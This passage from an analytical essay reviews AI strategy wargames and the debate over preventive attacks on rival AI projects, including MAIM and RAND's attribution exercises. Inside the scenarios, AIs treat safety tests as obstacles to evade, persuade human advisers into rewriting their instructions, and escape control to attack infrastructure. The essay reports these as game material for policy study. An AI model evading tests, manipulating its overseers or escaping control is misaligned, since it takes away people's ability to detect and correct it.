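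In the second run, China had the alarmed and competent government, and the AIs won easily. China put all its resources into catching up in computing power and could be ahead of the Americans on safety, but it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that were not worried about losing control. It also had little time, because the game started about nine months before superintelligence arrived. One of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal.

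Both runs had a government that understood the danger, but only the American government had enough power to make others stop. Because the scenario made one government believe from the start that AI was dangerous, the runs show what an alarmed government might achieve, but not how often governments become alarmed. Each version was run only once, so chance or the choice of players could also explain part of the difference in outcomes.

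The person playing the AI can also create false beliefs. In the second run, the AIs became persuasive before they were generally more intelligent than people. Every important player soon had AI advisers, and the AIs exploited disagreements between people to advance their goals. An AI that obeys its instructions may still become dangerous if it can influence people to rewrite those instructions in its favor. The exercise partly assumed this level of persuasiveness, and one participant doubted that real AIs would reach it.

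Organisers can change a game's scenario while keeping most of its mechanics. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how Sentient Futures ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged, then rewrote the scenario around animal welfare. Organisers could use the same approach to give several groups scenarios that differ only in which government is worried.

### Ambiguous danger with a rival close behind

In both Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise, players must decide whether to go ahead with an AI that may be dangerous while a competitor may be about to overtake them. The two games differ in how the danger is unknown to players.

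| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What players do not know about the AI | Whether it will pass the safety roll | Which goals it has |
| Who knows during play | Nobody | The AI's player |
| What players can do about it | Complete more safety research | Test the AI, restrict it or pause |
| Game time in half an hour of play | Two years | A few months |

In Intelligence Rising, a team can improve its odds by waiting, but it cannot find out before the roll whether a system is safe. Teams went ahead when a rival was close behind. They behaved much as they would have if they had known the exact odds and cared mainly about winning, so the rules explain this pattern better than a lack of information does.

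In the AI Futures exercise, the AI has definite goals, and a good enough test could reveal them. The companies that tested for the wrong kind of misbehaviour went ahead because they lacked information that a better test might have given them. The rules also contributed to this result, by letting the AI's player treat the tests as a problem to get round and by giving the humans only a few months to notice.

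Whether players paused depended more on who was ahead than on how clear the danger was. Teams in Intelligence Rising paused before anyone could deploy advanced AI, and an American government with a commanding lead could organise a pause in the AI Futures exercise. A worried government in second place had fewer options, and in Intelligence Rising it often tried to steal the leader's technology or attacked. In the AI Futures run that the AIs won, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories even more valuable, because each month's output was now a larger share of what remained.

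## Attacking a rival believed to be close to AGI

In Intelligence Rising, teams that had fallen behind sometimes attacked the leading team. A preventive attack uses sabotage, hacking or force to stop a rival before it gains a capability. It can help only if the rival is on course to gain that capability, which the attacker rarely knows for certain. A real government would have to rely on an intelligence estimate that could be wrong.

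### The decision in numbers

Suppose Norland's ministers expect their country to lose 100 units if Velia builds AGI first. Attacking Velia's data centres would halve that loss but cause Norland a separate loss of 20. If Velia is close to AGI, Norland loses 100 by waiting and 70 by attacking. If Velia is not close, Norland loses nothing by waiting and 20 by attacking.

If p is the probability that Velia is close, waiting has an expected loss of 100p and attacking one of 20 + 50p. Attacking is better when p is above 40%. More generally, attacking pays when

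p > cost of the attack / loss that the attack prevents,

which is 20/50 here.

Norland starts with an estimate of 30% that Velia is close to AGI. It would lose 30 on average by waiting and 35 by attacking, so it waits. Its intelligence service then starts sending reports. The service raises an alarm in 80% of reports if Velia is close and in 30% if it is not. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises Norland's estimate to 53%, and a report without an alarm lowers it to 11%. Norland now attacks after every alarm.

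| Velia's position and the report | Cases in 100 | What Norland does | Norland's loss in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, alarm | 24 | Attacks | 70 |
| Close, no alarm | 6 | Waits | 100 |
| Not close, alarm | 21 | Attacks | 20 |
| Not close, no alarm | 49 | Waits | 0 |

Without the reports, Norland never attacks. With them, it attacks in 45 cases out of 100, and in 21 of those Velia is not close to AGI. The reports still benefit Norland, because they reduce its average loss from 30 to 27. Nearly half of its attacks hit a rival that was no immediate threat, even though the ministers know the error rates and reason correctly. If an inquiry later found that Velia had been years from AGI, it could not conclude from this alone that the ministers had been careless.

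The calculation leaves out Velia's losses. If Velia loses 40 in each attack, its average loss is 18, six times what Norland gains from the reports.

Better information can also prevent attacks. With perfect reports, Norland would attack in only 30 cases out of 100, always against a rival that was close, and its average loss would fall to 21. Even the imperfect reports would lead a more frightened government to attack less often. Ministers who initially saw a 50% chance that the rival was close would always attack without a report, but with the reports they would attack only after an alarm, in 55 cases out of 100.

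A false belief about how reliable the reports are is more damaging. Suppose the reports give an alarm 60% of the time when Velia is not close, but the ministers still think the figure is 30%. An alarm should then raise their estimate only to 36%, which is too low to justify an attack. They attack anyway, in 66 cases out of 100, and lose 31 on average, which is worse than they would have done with no intelligence.

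### When the rival can respond

The analysis so far has treated Velia as a passive target. If Velia expects an attack, it can threaten to retaliate, protect its data centres or strike first. Each of these options changes the probability at which Norland should attack.

| What changes | Attacking pays above | What Norland does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | Attacks after an alarm |
| There is a one-in-ten risk of a war that costs Norland 100 | 60% | Waits even after an alarm |
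| Velia protects its data centres, so an attack prevents a loss of 30 instead of 50 | 67% | Waits even after an alarm |
| Norland fears that Velia will strike first, which adds 10 to the expected loss from waiting | 20% | Attacks without any report |

A small risk of war is enough to deter Norland if it thinks Velia would know whom to blame. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, raises the problem of attribution in the volume that RAND published with Perry World House. Velia would know who launched a large missile strike, but it might not know who was behind a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. Norland might choose a covert attack because it expects to escape retaliation.

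The situation in the last row of the table can arise even if neither side wants a war. If Velia thinks there is a 45% chance that Norland will attack, it expects to lose 18 by doing nothing. If Velia could destroy Norland's means of attack while losing only 15, it would do better to strike first. Norland can work this out too, and then has a reason to attack before Velia does.

Velia might also give up its attempt to build AGI, which is the purpose of threatening an attack. False alarms weaken its incentive to do so. Suppose Velia gains 25 by racing for AGI and loses 40 whenever Norland attacks. If it races, Norland attacks 80% of the time and Velia loses 7 on average. If it holds back, Norland still attacks 30% of the time and Velia loses 12 on average. Velia therefore races, although it would have held back without false alarms.

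Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, explains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) that a threat works only if the threatened state has some reassurance that it will escape punishment by complying. Norland cannot give that reassurance while it so often mistakes a rival's restraint for racing.

### What leaders think is at stake

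The loss of 100 is also a belief that nobody can check before AGI exists. Ministers who put it at 200 would attack at any probability above 20%, so their initial estimate of 30% would be enough. Ministers who put it at 50 would attack only above 80%.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that could make a preventive attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI quotes their conclusion that the odds are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. Import AI describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since convincing leaders that AGI will be powerful may also convince them to attack. Saying nothing is also risky, because leaders who learn of the danger late will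 have less time to find another response.

James Fearon argues in the Perry World House volume that AGI will probably not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one blow or build a perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would be extremely complex, nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or cut its systems off from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could survive a rival's AGI, and attacking to prevent it would be harder to justify. Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they expect, so a government that fears a disarming strike might still attack even if such a strike is technically impossible.

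The beliefs that lead one state to race toward AGI can lead another to attack it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers an American government that races because it thinks superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states put survival first. If those assumptions are right, China has just as strong a reason to stop the United States, so the argument for racing is also a reason to expect a war between great powers.

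### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for controlling this danger is to make the threat of sabotage explicit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists deterrence as one of three parts of their strategy, alongside nonproliferation and competitiveness.

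"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a state which tries to dominate the world through superintelligence will provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. If every state knows this, none should try. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before its rival's project succeeds.

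In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja respond to critics of MAIM by arguing that it mostly describes what frightened states would do anyway, and that its recommendations would make their behaviour more orderly. The argument depends on four premises: rivals can see each other's progress, sabotage works, states believe the threat, and escalation stays limited.

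### Seeing a rival's progress

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an advanced AI project is hard to keep secret, because it needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and because well-funded spies can get past the security of most AI companies. They suggest watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation without human help. They consider this the most plausible route to a sudden and overwhelming lead, and the best candidate for a red line, meaning a step that would provoke sabotage. They reject "AGI" as a red line because the term is too vague for a rival to know what it must not do.

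Lonergan doubts that a state could define reliable signs that a rival is approaching the critical point. The threat of attack also assumes that a state either is or is not developing superintelligence, and that others will notice when it starts. Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps, uneven across fields, with no obvious moment to attack. Mazarr also thinks intelligence on a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war.

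An intelligence recursion is a clearer threshold than AGI, but it could also arrive gradually. A company might let AI do half of its research, then most of it, then all but the final approval. Satellites can measure the heat from the company's data centre, but not how often its researchers overrule the AI.

Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Even on that timeline, a rival has to notice the recursion early. A foreign government that took eight weeks to notice, as OpenAI did with the Medicare break-in, would miss a recursion lasting a month but would still have time to act against one lasting a year.

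Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early or by mistake. They reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and checks on where chips are located could reduce it. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the race, but MAIM assumes that rivals can see enough of each other's AI work, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that for now they may not. In formal models of verification, better detection can deter cheating, although an agreement to allow inspections would need some trust.

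### Whether sabotage would work

A government could attack a rival's AI project in many ways, from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also lists energy infrastructure as a possible target. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt because they have weak security and depend on expensive hardware and a fragile supply of chips, which a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting a project against all these attacks would take enough time and money to slow it down.

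Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against trying to destroy a whole national industry, but a weaker one against trying to delay one leading project, which might depend on a few sites or a single supplier. Delay would still leave the attacker to decide what to do next, because the company may have copies of its model elsewhere and its researchers will still know how they built it.

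The value of a delay depends on how far behind the attacker is. If Norland's attack sets Velia back by a year, Norland takes the lead if it was six months behind, but is still four years behind if it was five years behind. The states with the least to gain from limited sabotage may be the most tempted to go to war. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer an outright preventive war if it loses hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

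Sabotage that does the attacker little harm creates a different problem. Suppose a covert cyberattack causes Norland a loss of only 2 and prevents a loss of 10. The attack is worthwhile at any probability above 20%, so Norland would launch it on its initial estimate of 30% without waiting for an alarm. States might then sabotage each other continually, even when the rival was not racing. This resembles the mutual sabotage in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where RAND also found that adding AGI-related "wonder weapons" or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes made the race less stable.

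### Whether rivals would believe the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to take the threat seriously because no great power would trust another with sole control of superintelligence. Some critics doubt that governments have enough foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and military hackers already prepare attacks on foreign computer systems as part of their jobs. A government would therefore probably have the means of attack ready, but a president might not use them on the basis of a disputed estimate.

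Mazarr questions the credibility of threats to attack, because leaders would have to risk a war between great powers on ambiguous evidence. Lonergan adds that if everyone expects superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be large enough to outweigh it. She also points out that the firms developing AI may have different interests from their governments. A threat that frightens ministers may have little effect on a company if they don't know what it is doing or cannot stop it.

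Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well keep going and hope the project survives.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to Velia and an attempt to build it costs 20. Velia does better by trying unless sabotage has more than an 80% chance of stopping the attempt. If Velia also has to spend 30 on protection, the attempt costs 50 and that threshold falls to 50%. But the protection would presumably make sabotage less likely to succeed, so the threat could make Velia's project more expensive without ending it.

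Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even then, because Velia would have less to spend on research, might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and would reveal its intentions by protecting the project despite repeated warnings. The last reason is doubtful, because a state that fears an unprovoked attack would also protect its data centres. Norland could not tell from the fortifications whether Velia was frightened or ambitious.

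Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague threat can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no state has taken down the American power grid. The comparison only partly fits, because the grid threat is deterrence by punishment (harming an attacker afterwards), while MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial (preventing the rival from getting what it wants). Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The grid is also either working or not, while a rival could be halfway to a recursion without observers agreeing that it is.

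The threat would carry more weight if other countries came to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that few people see it that way yet, but expect this to change as security experts understand the stakes. A year later, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal", 2026), a German news article, reported that an American expert had proposed military strikes on data centres to prevent a Chinese breakthrough. One headline is weak evidence of public opinion, but it suggests that a government carrying out such a strike would still have to work hard to justify it.

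### Keeping escalation limited

The last premise matters most, because a rule that prevented one dangerous project but started a nuclear war would have failed. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that rivals understand in advance. A state would begin with minor disruption to signal concern and reserve physical attacks for a rival that ignored the warnings. They also want governments to discuss red lines, tie any sabotage to specific security interests and let each other verify what their AI projects are doing.

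Mazarr thinks the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research with growing suspicion. He argues that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war. Each superpower knew its forces could survive a first strike, so it did not have to act at the first sign of danger. MAIM instead requires AI projects to remain vulnerable and states to be ready to strike first.

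Hendrycks and Khoja answer that comparisons with mutual assured destruction are unhelpful because MAIM depends on features specific to AI. They compare it instead with American action to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and Iran were also at war by the spring of 2026. Preventive action may not have caused that war, but the example offers little reassurance that such action would stay limited between nuclear powers.

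An escalation ladder also requires both sides to agree on which step they are on. If Norland corrupts a training run as a mild warning, Velia may mistake the failure for an ordinary software fault. If a real fault ruins the next run, Velia may blame Norland. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can work without anyone knowing who carried out an attack. An anonymous attack can stop a project, but it does little as a warning if the target cannot tell who sent it or whether it was meant as one.

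Hendrycks and Khoja propose regular talks and inspections, which would reduce such mistakes even if nobody threatened sabotage. They doubt, however, that rivals would accept inspections without the pressure of that threat.

### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller propose almost the opposite of keeping AI projects vulnerable. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however the technology develops and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

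In a September podcast, RAND (2026) compared the transition to AGI to running unmapped rapids, where the current is strong, the government can steer only a little, and a route that looked safe may lead to a boulder. On this view, avoiding disaster matters more than getting ahead of a rival.

The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where it meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s, American leaders feared a surprise attack that would destroy their forces. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had weapons that would survive such an attack. Leaders could then wait, check a warning and survive a mistake. Frelinger, a former nuclear analyst, said the system had become more forgiving and called time an asset.

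The strategy changes the factors in the second and third rows of the earlier table. If an attack on Norland's data centres would achieve little, or would probably bring retaliation, Velia has less reason to attack even if it believes Norland is close to AGI. Rideout's main advantage over MAIM is that its protection does not depend on either side correctly judging how close the other is to AGI.

In the Perry World House volume, Mueller divides ways of preventing such attacks into three groups. A state can protect its facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation that would outweigh the gains from attacking, or offer rewards such as shared technology so that the rival prefers the status quo. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines elements of the first and third. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack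 each other's AI progress, while investing in intelligence, keeping up in AI research and making society more resilient. Mazarr and Mueller were both RAND critics of MAIM, so their proposals are more variations on one position than independent support for it.

Mazarr wants transparency to reassure China, but he also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, and these two proposals could conflict. Hiding facilities makes them harder to attack, but it also prevents a rival from seeing that they are years from AGI.

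Protection can also provoke an attack if a rival sees it coming. Suppose Norland puts the chance that Velia is close at 45%. Attacking now has an expected loss of 42.5. Waiting for next year's intelligence report and attacking only after an alarm has an expected loss of 37.5, so Norland waits. Then suppose Velia announces that its data centres will be bombproof before that report arrives. Norland could no longer attack later, so waiting has an expected loss of 45 and attacking immediately becomes the better choice. States may therefore be safer if they start protecting their facilities early, while nobody thinks AGI is near. Hendrycks and Khoja instead advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

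This disagreement comes from different expectations about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects slow and uneven progress that never gives one country total superiority, and Frelinger says the transition may last longer than many people imagine. If they are right, there is time to adapt and little reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could leave every other state helpless within months or years. In that case, a country that has only protected its own data centres may still lose everything to a rival that has done the same. They argue that governments cannot stake their security on AI companies being wrong about automated research. Starting a war on the basis of those companies' predictions would also be unsafe.

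### Breakwater

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about whether to attack a rival, in which the United States and China compete to build AGI. A country might attack parts of its rival's AI industry to secure its own lead or to keep the rival from reaching AGI first. The attack could use military force, hacking or other means that states do not normally use in peacetime.

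The designers want to know when competitors would resort to such attacks, how beliefs about the speed and timing of AI progress affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND calls its lessons from the early plays "initial observations and hypotheses". These are for later games to test, and they cannot show how likely a real attack is.

It is hard to predict from theory how timelines affect the decision to attack. A team that expects its rival to reach AGI within a year has more reason to attack than one that expects this to take ten years. It also has less time to check its intelligence reports, protect its own facilities or negotiate. But if AGI is only weeks away, an attack may come too late, particularly if the rival has already copied its model to other sites. Attacks could therefore be most common when players think AGI is near but still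 preventable, and a game that compared only short timelines with long ones might miss this.

Players who expect AGI soon may attack because they think the rival is close or because they think they will not get another chance, and a record of their moves does not show which. To separate these motives, a control team could give two groups the same estimate of the rival's progress and tell only one of them that the rival's data centres will soon be too well protected to attack. If that group attacks more often, the difference is due to the closing opportunity.

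The attack decision also suggests that teams would probably attack less often when they expect retaliation, when an attack would achieve little, or when their intelligence rarely gives false alarms. Expecting retaliation or little gain should restrain players whatever they believe about the rival's progress. More accurate intelligence may not restrain them, since Norland never attacked on its initial estimate of 30% and began to attack only once it had reports good enough to act on.

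## Judging claims that cannot be checked in time

Norland's ministers knew how often their intelligence reports gave false alarms, so they could calculate when an attack would be worthwhile. Officials in a real crisis would seldom have such figures, and the president might want their advice before anyone could check what they had heard. RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises put players in that position. Depending on the scenario, players hear that China plans to build AGI within a year, that an American company has already built it, or that someone has turned the country's own robots and drones against it.

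### A two-hour meeting

RAND used the Day After method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to other fields. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about a fictional conflict between the United States and Iran. RAND ran the exercise six times between January and June 1995, revising it along the way.

The AGI exercises belong to RAND's Infinite Potential series, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. In each session, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. They play members of the Principals Committee, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

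An expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The players discuss what the crisis means for the United States, consider courses of action and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the expert returns with news, usually bad, and the players give advice again. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their earlier advice given what they have learned since.

A notetaker records the judgements on which the advice depended, the capabilities that players wished the government had (even if the discussion only implied them), and the "playbooks", or plans prepared in advance, that players thought it needed. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs. This method suits RAND's aim of helping the government prepare, but it yields more detail about what players wished for than about what they decided. The wishes also depend on the scenario. For example, players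 who do not know who attacked them will want a better way to find out.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

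A well-placed spy could confirm the decision and the budget behind the Chinese plan, but the deadline is a forecast, and the leaders who set it may be wrong. The company's claim is easier to check in principle, since its system exists and someone could test it. But the company has chosen what counts as AGI, and it will receive more help if the government believes the claim.

The players realised that they had to judge whether these technical claims were true. They could not test the claims during the meeting, so they relied on their existing beliefs about AGI, which led them to give different advice.

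One such belief, about what AGI is, shaped the advice that Predd and colleagues recorded. Smith and colleagues describe two common approaches to defining AGI. Some definitions require a system that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, while others emphasise a system's ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. Suppose two players accept that the company has built AGI. One uses the broad human-level definition and expects companies and ministries to need years to put the system to use. The other thinks of rapid self-improvement and expects overwhelming power within weeks. The first can recommend hearings and a new law, but the second has to decide before Congress could meet.

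Researchers can sometimes leave AGI loosely defined. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that he and Frelinger are not attached to a particular definition, because most of their argument applies to any AI with similar abilities. Players who had to say how soon the president must act could not define the term so loosely.

The players also disagreed about what would happen if China reached AGI first, although they had received the same briefing. Those who expected a first-mover advantage more seriously considered options that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity recommended accelerating American progress or countering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

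Predd and colleagues also report some agreement among players, who often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and saw opportunities to give AI companies access to proprietary or even classified data. Some of this advice fits poorly with a 12-month deadline, since new power plants usually take longer than that to build. That advice makes more sense for a player who doubts the deadline or expects the competition to continue after it.

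RAND's analysts inferred from the discussions which beliefs were driving the advice, but players' policy preferences could also have shaped their beliefs. A player who already wanted a tougher policy on China might have chosen a definition of AGI that made one seem urgent. Asking each player for a definition before the briefing would help to separate the two effects, and assigning definitions at random would do so better. All six groups also heard about the Chinese programme before the American company's request, which may have made them more willing to help the company.

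### What a test would have settled

Players wanted the government to better understand advanced AI at home and abroad. In his own summary of the six runs, Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, lists credible technical verification among the main needs.

A company in Norland says it has built AGI and asks for a crash programme that would cost 20. The programme would bring Norland 100 if the claim is true and the lead lasts, and nothing otherwise. Three ministers all put the chance that the claim is true at 50%, but disagree about whether the lead would last. The table shows each minister's expected gain from the programme, net of its cost.

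| Minister's estimate that a lead would last | Before a test | If a test confirms the claim | If a test refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25, so supports it | 70, so supports it | −20, so opposes it |
| 30% | −5, so opposes it | 10, so supports it | −20, so opposes it |
| 10% | −15, so opposes it | −10, so opposes it | −20, so opposes it |

If the test refutes the claim, all three ministers oppose the programme, and Norland saves its money. If the test confirms the claim, only the second minister changes sides. The first becomes more confident, and the third is still opposed. The gap between their estimates of the programme's value grows from 40 to 80, because the question they disagree on now matters more.

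A minister who feared AGI itself might instead seek an agreement with Velia sooner, because proof that the company had succeeded would make the danger more immediate. Good evidence about capability could therefore increase disagreement between cautious and competitive ministers.

The players in Two Moonshots seem to have recognised part of this problem, because they also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting first-mover advantage. No test of the company's system could establish that, because it depends on how soon rivals catch up, how well governments use the technology and whether progress continues. Nobody can observe these in advance. Better assessment could have exposed a false claim by the company and changed the advice of players who were close to undecided, but it probably would not have swayed the firmest advocates of racing or negotiation.

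### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency is about attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. In the first turn, someone has attacked computer-controlled machines and equipment across the United States, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks have occurred around the world. Players do not know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control did it. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories.

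Smith and colleagues describe four runs held over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had a single official among its 12 players and another consisted entirely of officials, yet in all four runs the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
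|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players considered these responses incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for China's help in searching the world's networks for a rogue AI. In this scenario, better assessment could have changed the advice, and the second turn offers some evidence that it did. Once players knew that AI agents were responsible, groups in all four runs said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital.

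That evidence has limits. The threat was also much worse by the second turn, so players might have wanted more international help regardless of who was to blame. The organisers had invited players to consider attribution in the first turn, which partly explains why it dominated the discussion. They also presented the second-turn finding as confirmed, whereas a real intelligence agency might report moderate confidence and another agency might disagree with it. In July 2026, for instance, Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken into its systems but not whose agent it was.

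Even after the attacker was named, players wanted to know whether such an attack was deliberate or an accident, and what a rogue agent might be trying to achieve. In all four runs, they wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to understand the agents' motives well enough to communicate with them. A player who thinks the agents might negotiate has a reason to hold back some of those attacks, so knowing the motive could matter as much as knowing who the attacker is.

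### How long to wait for an answer

Attribution is useful only if it arrives before the decision. Suppose an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency hits Norland, and its ministers estimate a 40% chance that Velia is responsible and a 60% chance that a rogue AI is. The table shows Norland's losses if it responds at once.

| Response | Loss if Velia did it | Loss if a rogue AI did it | Expected loss |
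|---|---|---|---|
| Confront Velia | 20 | 100 | 68 |
| Work with Velia | 90 | 20 | 48 |

If the ministers have to guess, they should work with Velia. Knowing the culprit would let them choose correctly and lose only 20, which is 28 less than they should expect to lose by guessing. But the attack continues while they wait, adding 10 to their losses each day. They should therefore wait if investigators can name the culprit within two days, and act on their best guess if it will take three days or more. A week-long investigation, as in RAND's scenario, would take too long to be worth waiting for, however accurate it was.

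The ministers can gain time with measures that help no matter who is responsible. If protecting the power grid and disconnecting suspect data centres cut the daily damage from 10 to 3, the damage over a week would total 21, and it would be worth waiting for the answer. Players in Robot Insurgency looked for such measures and called them "no-regret" options. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

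Disconnecting a data centre that runs a hospital's records does harm too. The players did not know which systems were most at risk, and they doubted that the government could shut down only selected ones. They relied instead on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which did not show which systems were vulnerable. Better information about those vulnerabilities would have changed what they could do immediately, even if they had not identified a culprit.

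Uncertainty can make players slower or more aggressive, depending on what they are uncertain about. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a separate set of cyber crisis games, in which players who were less sure that a government was behind an attack responded more slowly and tentatively. One player described the problem as having to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". In Robot Insurgency, players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures. These findings are compatible, since players have a reason to wait if they don't know who attacked them, but a reason to act quickly if they expect another attack. A player in both situations may well target the most convenient suspect, although neither set of games shows how often that happens.

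### Cyber Surprise

At the start of Cyber Surprise, US intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse and write code and fix weaknesses in it. American agencies are losing their long-standing secret access to Chinese networks because China is closing security gaps at unprecedented speed. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon.

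*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on the exercise, describes six sessions held in 2025. In the scenario, the evidence pointed to China but did not prove it was responsible. The attacks could also have come from an AI that its Chinese operators no longer controlled, or from someone else exploiting the confusion. Players were still strikingly willing to escalate, according to the article. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model.

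Several players described the situation as "use it or lose it". This argument depends on believing that American access will soon be gone and that China has gained a lasting advantage. The briefing directly supported the first belief, but the players had little evidence for the second. They lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed.

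America's loss of access shows that LING MAO is good at defence. A system that can find flaws in Chinese software can probably find them in American software too, so the players had reason to fear that it could also attack. But the speed of the repairs does not show how large China's lead is or how long it will last. An American model six months behind might soon close gaps in American networks just as quickly.

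American officials could have investigated that possibility by asking American companies to demonstrate their best models. This would have been easier than spying on LING MAO and might have done more to change the advice. If players had learned that an American equivalent was nearly ready, they would have been much less afraid of a permanent shift in power. They would still have been losing their access to Chinese networks, however, so some would probably have wanted to use it anyway.

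Sabotage through the remaining access would also have shown China where that access was, and public proof of Chinese responsibility might have done the same. The access was one of the best ways to find out whether an attack was necessary, and a player who kept it secret could go on learning about LING MAO until the last gap closed.

Players in Cyber Surprise seemed more willing to escalate than those in the games that The Republic of Agora describes, although both groups had doubts about who the attacker was. This may be because their opportunity to act was closing. Many were also worried about China's lead, so sabotaging LING MAO would have looked worthwhile to them even if someone else had carried out the cyberattacks. Proof that China was innocent might therefore have changed how they justified the sabotage more than whether they recommended it.

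### When attribution has more than one answer

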